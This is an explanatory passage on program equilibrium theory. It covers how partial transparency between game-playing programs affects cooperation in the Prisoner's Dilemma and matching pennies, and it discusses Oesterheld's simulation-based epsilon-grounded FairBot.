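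Some information about an opponent's program is provably useless. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays any chosen action. Then the pure equilibria of the game between programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, because a player can defect without being noticed. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the game between programs has none either.

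When the code is completely hidden, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. An author can then toss a fair coin to choose between a program that always plays H and one that always plays T, and will win half the time. If the opponent could read the chosen program, it would know the result of the toss, so the agent would need to toss its own coin during play.

The paper tests intermediate cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. The players choose from the eight programs. Each program computes its move against every possible opponent and cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, so a higher α makes the condition for cooperating stricter.

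The more similar two programs are, the easier they are to confuse. In one set of experiments, similarity depends on how many opponents the programs treat differently, and in the other, on how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, from 0 (no information) to 1 (full identification). The researchers raised t in steps of 0.01, computed all the equilibria, and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

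With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate always, 11/18 of the time, or never. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

With less transparency, full cooperation appears at a threshold that rises with caution.

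| Caution α | Threshold when likeness depends on behaviour | Threshold when likeness depends on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling among four programs. These results assume that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold. The thresholds also depend on which eight programs were chosen, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

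A new calculation shows that much less information can be enough in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher's author chooses between always H and always T with a fair coin, and the mismatcher receives a belief that gives the correct program a probability of 0.51. The mismatcher can win every time by playing the winning reply to the more likely program, because in this model the belief always favors the correct program. The transparency level is only about 0.0003 on the paper's scale. If the mismatcher instead received a single noisy hint that is right 51% of the time, it would win only 51% of the matches, so the harm from a small leak depends on how reliable it is.

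### Programs that simulate each other

Proof search is one way to keep two programs from running each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) gives another, which he argues needs less computation. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain ends after 1/ε calls on average, or about 20 when ε = 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

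The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.1 at ε = 0.05. It could get 2 by cooperating, so cooperating is the best reply whenever ε is below 1/2.

The ε in Oesterheld's program only has to end the simulation, whereas an exploring agent uses its ε to try every action and learn the consequences. Exploration would sometimes make two ε-grounded FairBots defect against each other, but the random step in Oesterheld's program never does, because it always chooses cooperation.

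The same idea works in matching pennies if the program stops at a fair coin toss instead of a fixed move. This is also a new calculation. With probability ε, the matcher tosses a coin. Otherwise it runs the mismatcher and copies its move. If the mismatcher plays H with probability q, in the simulation as in the real match, the matcher wins with probability

1/2 + 2(1 − ε)(q − 1/2)².

The matcher's chance of winning is never below 1/2. Against a mismatcher that always plays H, it is 0.95 at ε = 0.1. If the mismatcher uses the same method but reverses the simulated move, q is 1/2 and each player wins half the time. The matcher has roughly the same guarantee as a mixed-strategy modal agent without proving anything, but it exploits a bias less fully because it copies one random run instead of always playing the more likely move. The matcher must also keep its random numbers private, and the simulation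 must finish in time.

Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program would have to run two others, and each of those would run two more. Unless ε is at least 1/2, the number of calls can grow without bound. The shared random sequence that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer use in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* avoids this problem. They show that without shared randomness, simulation still supports more equilibria than Oesterheld's original program, but not all those that Tennenholtz's comparison of program texts can support. Matching pennies doesn't need shared randomness, because private coins are enough.
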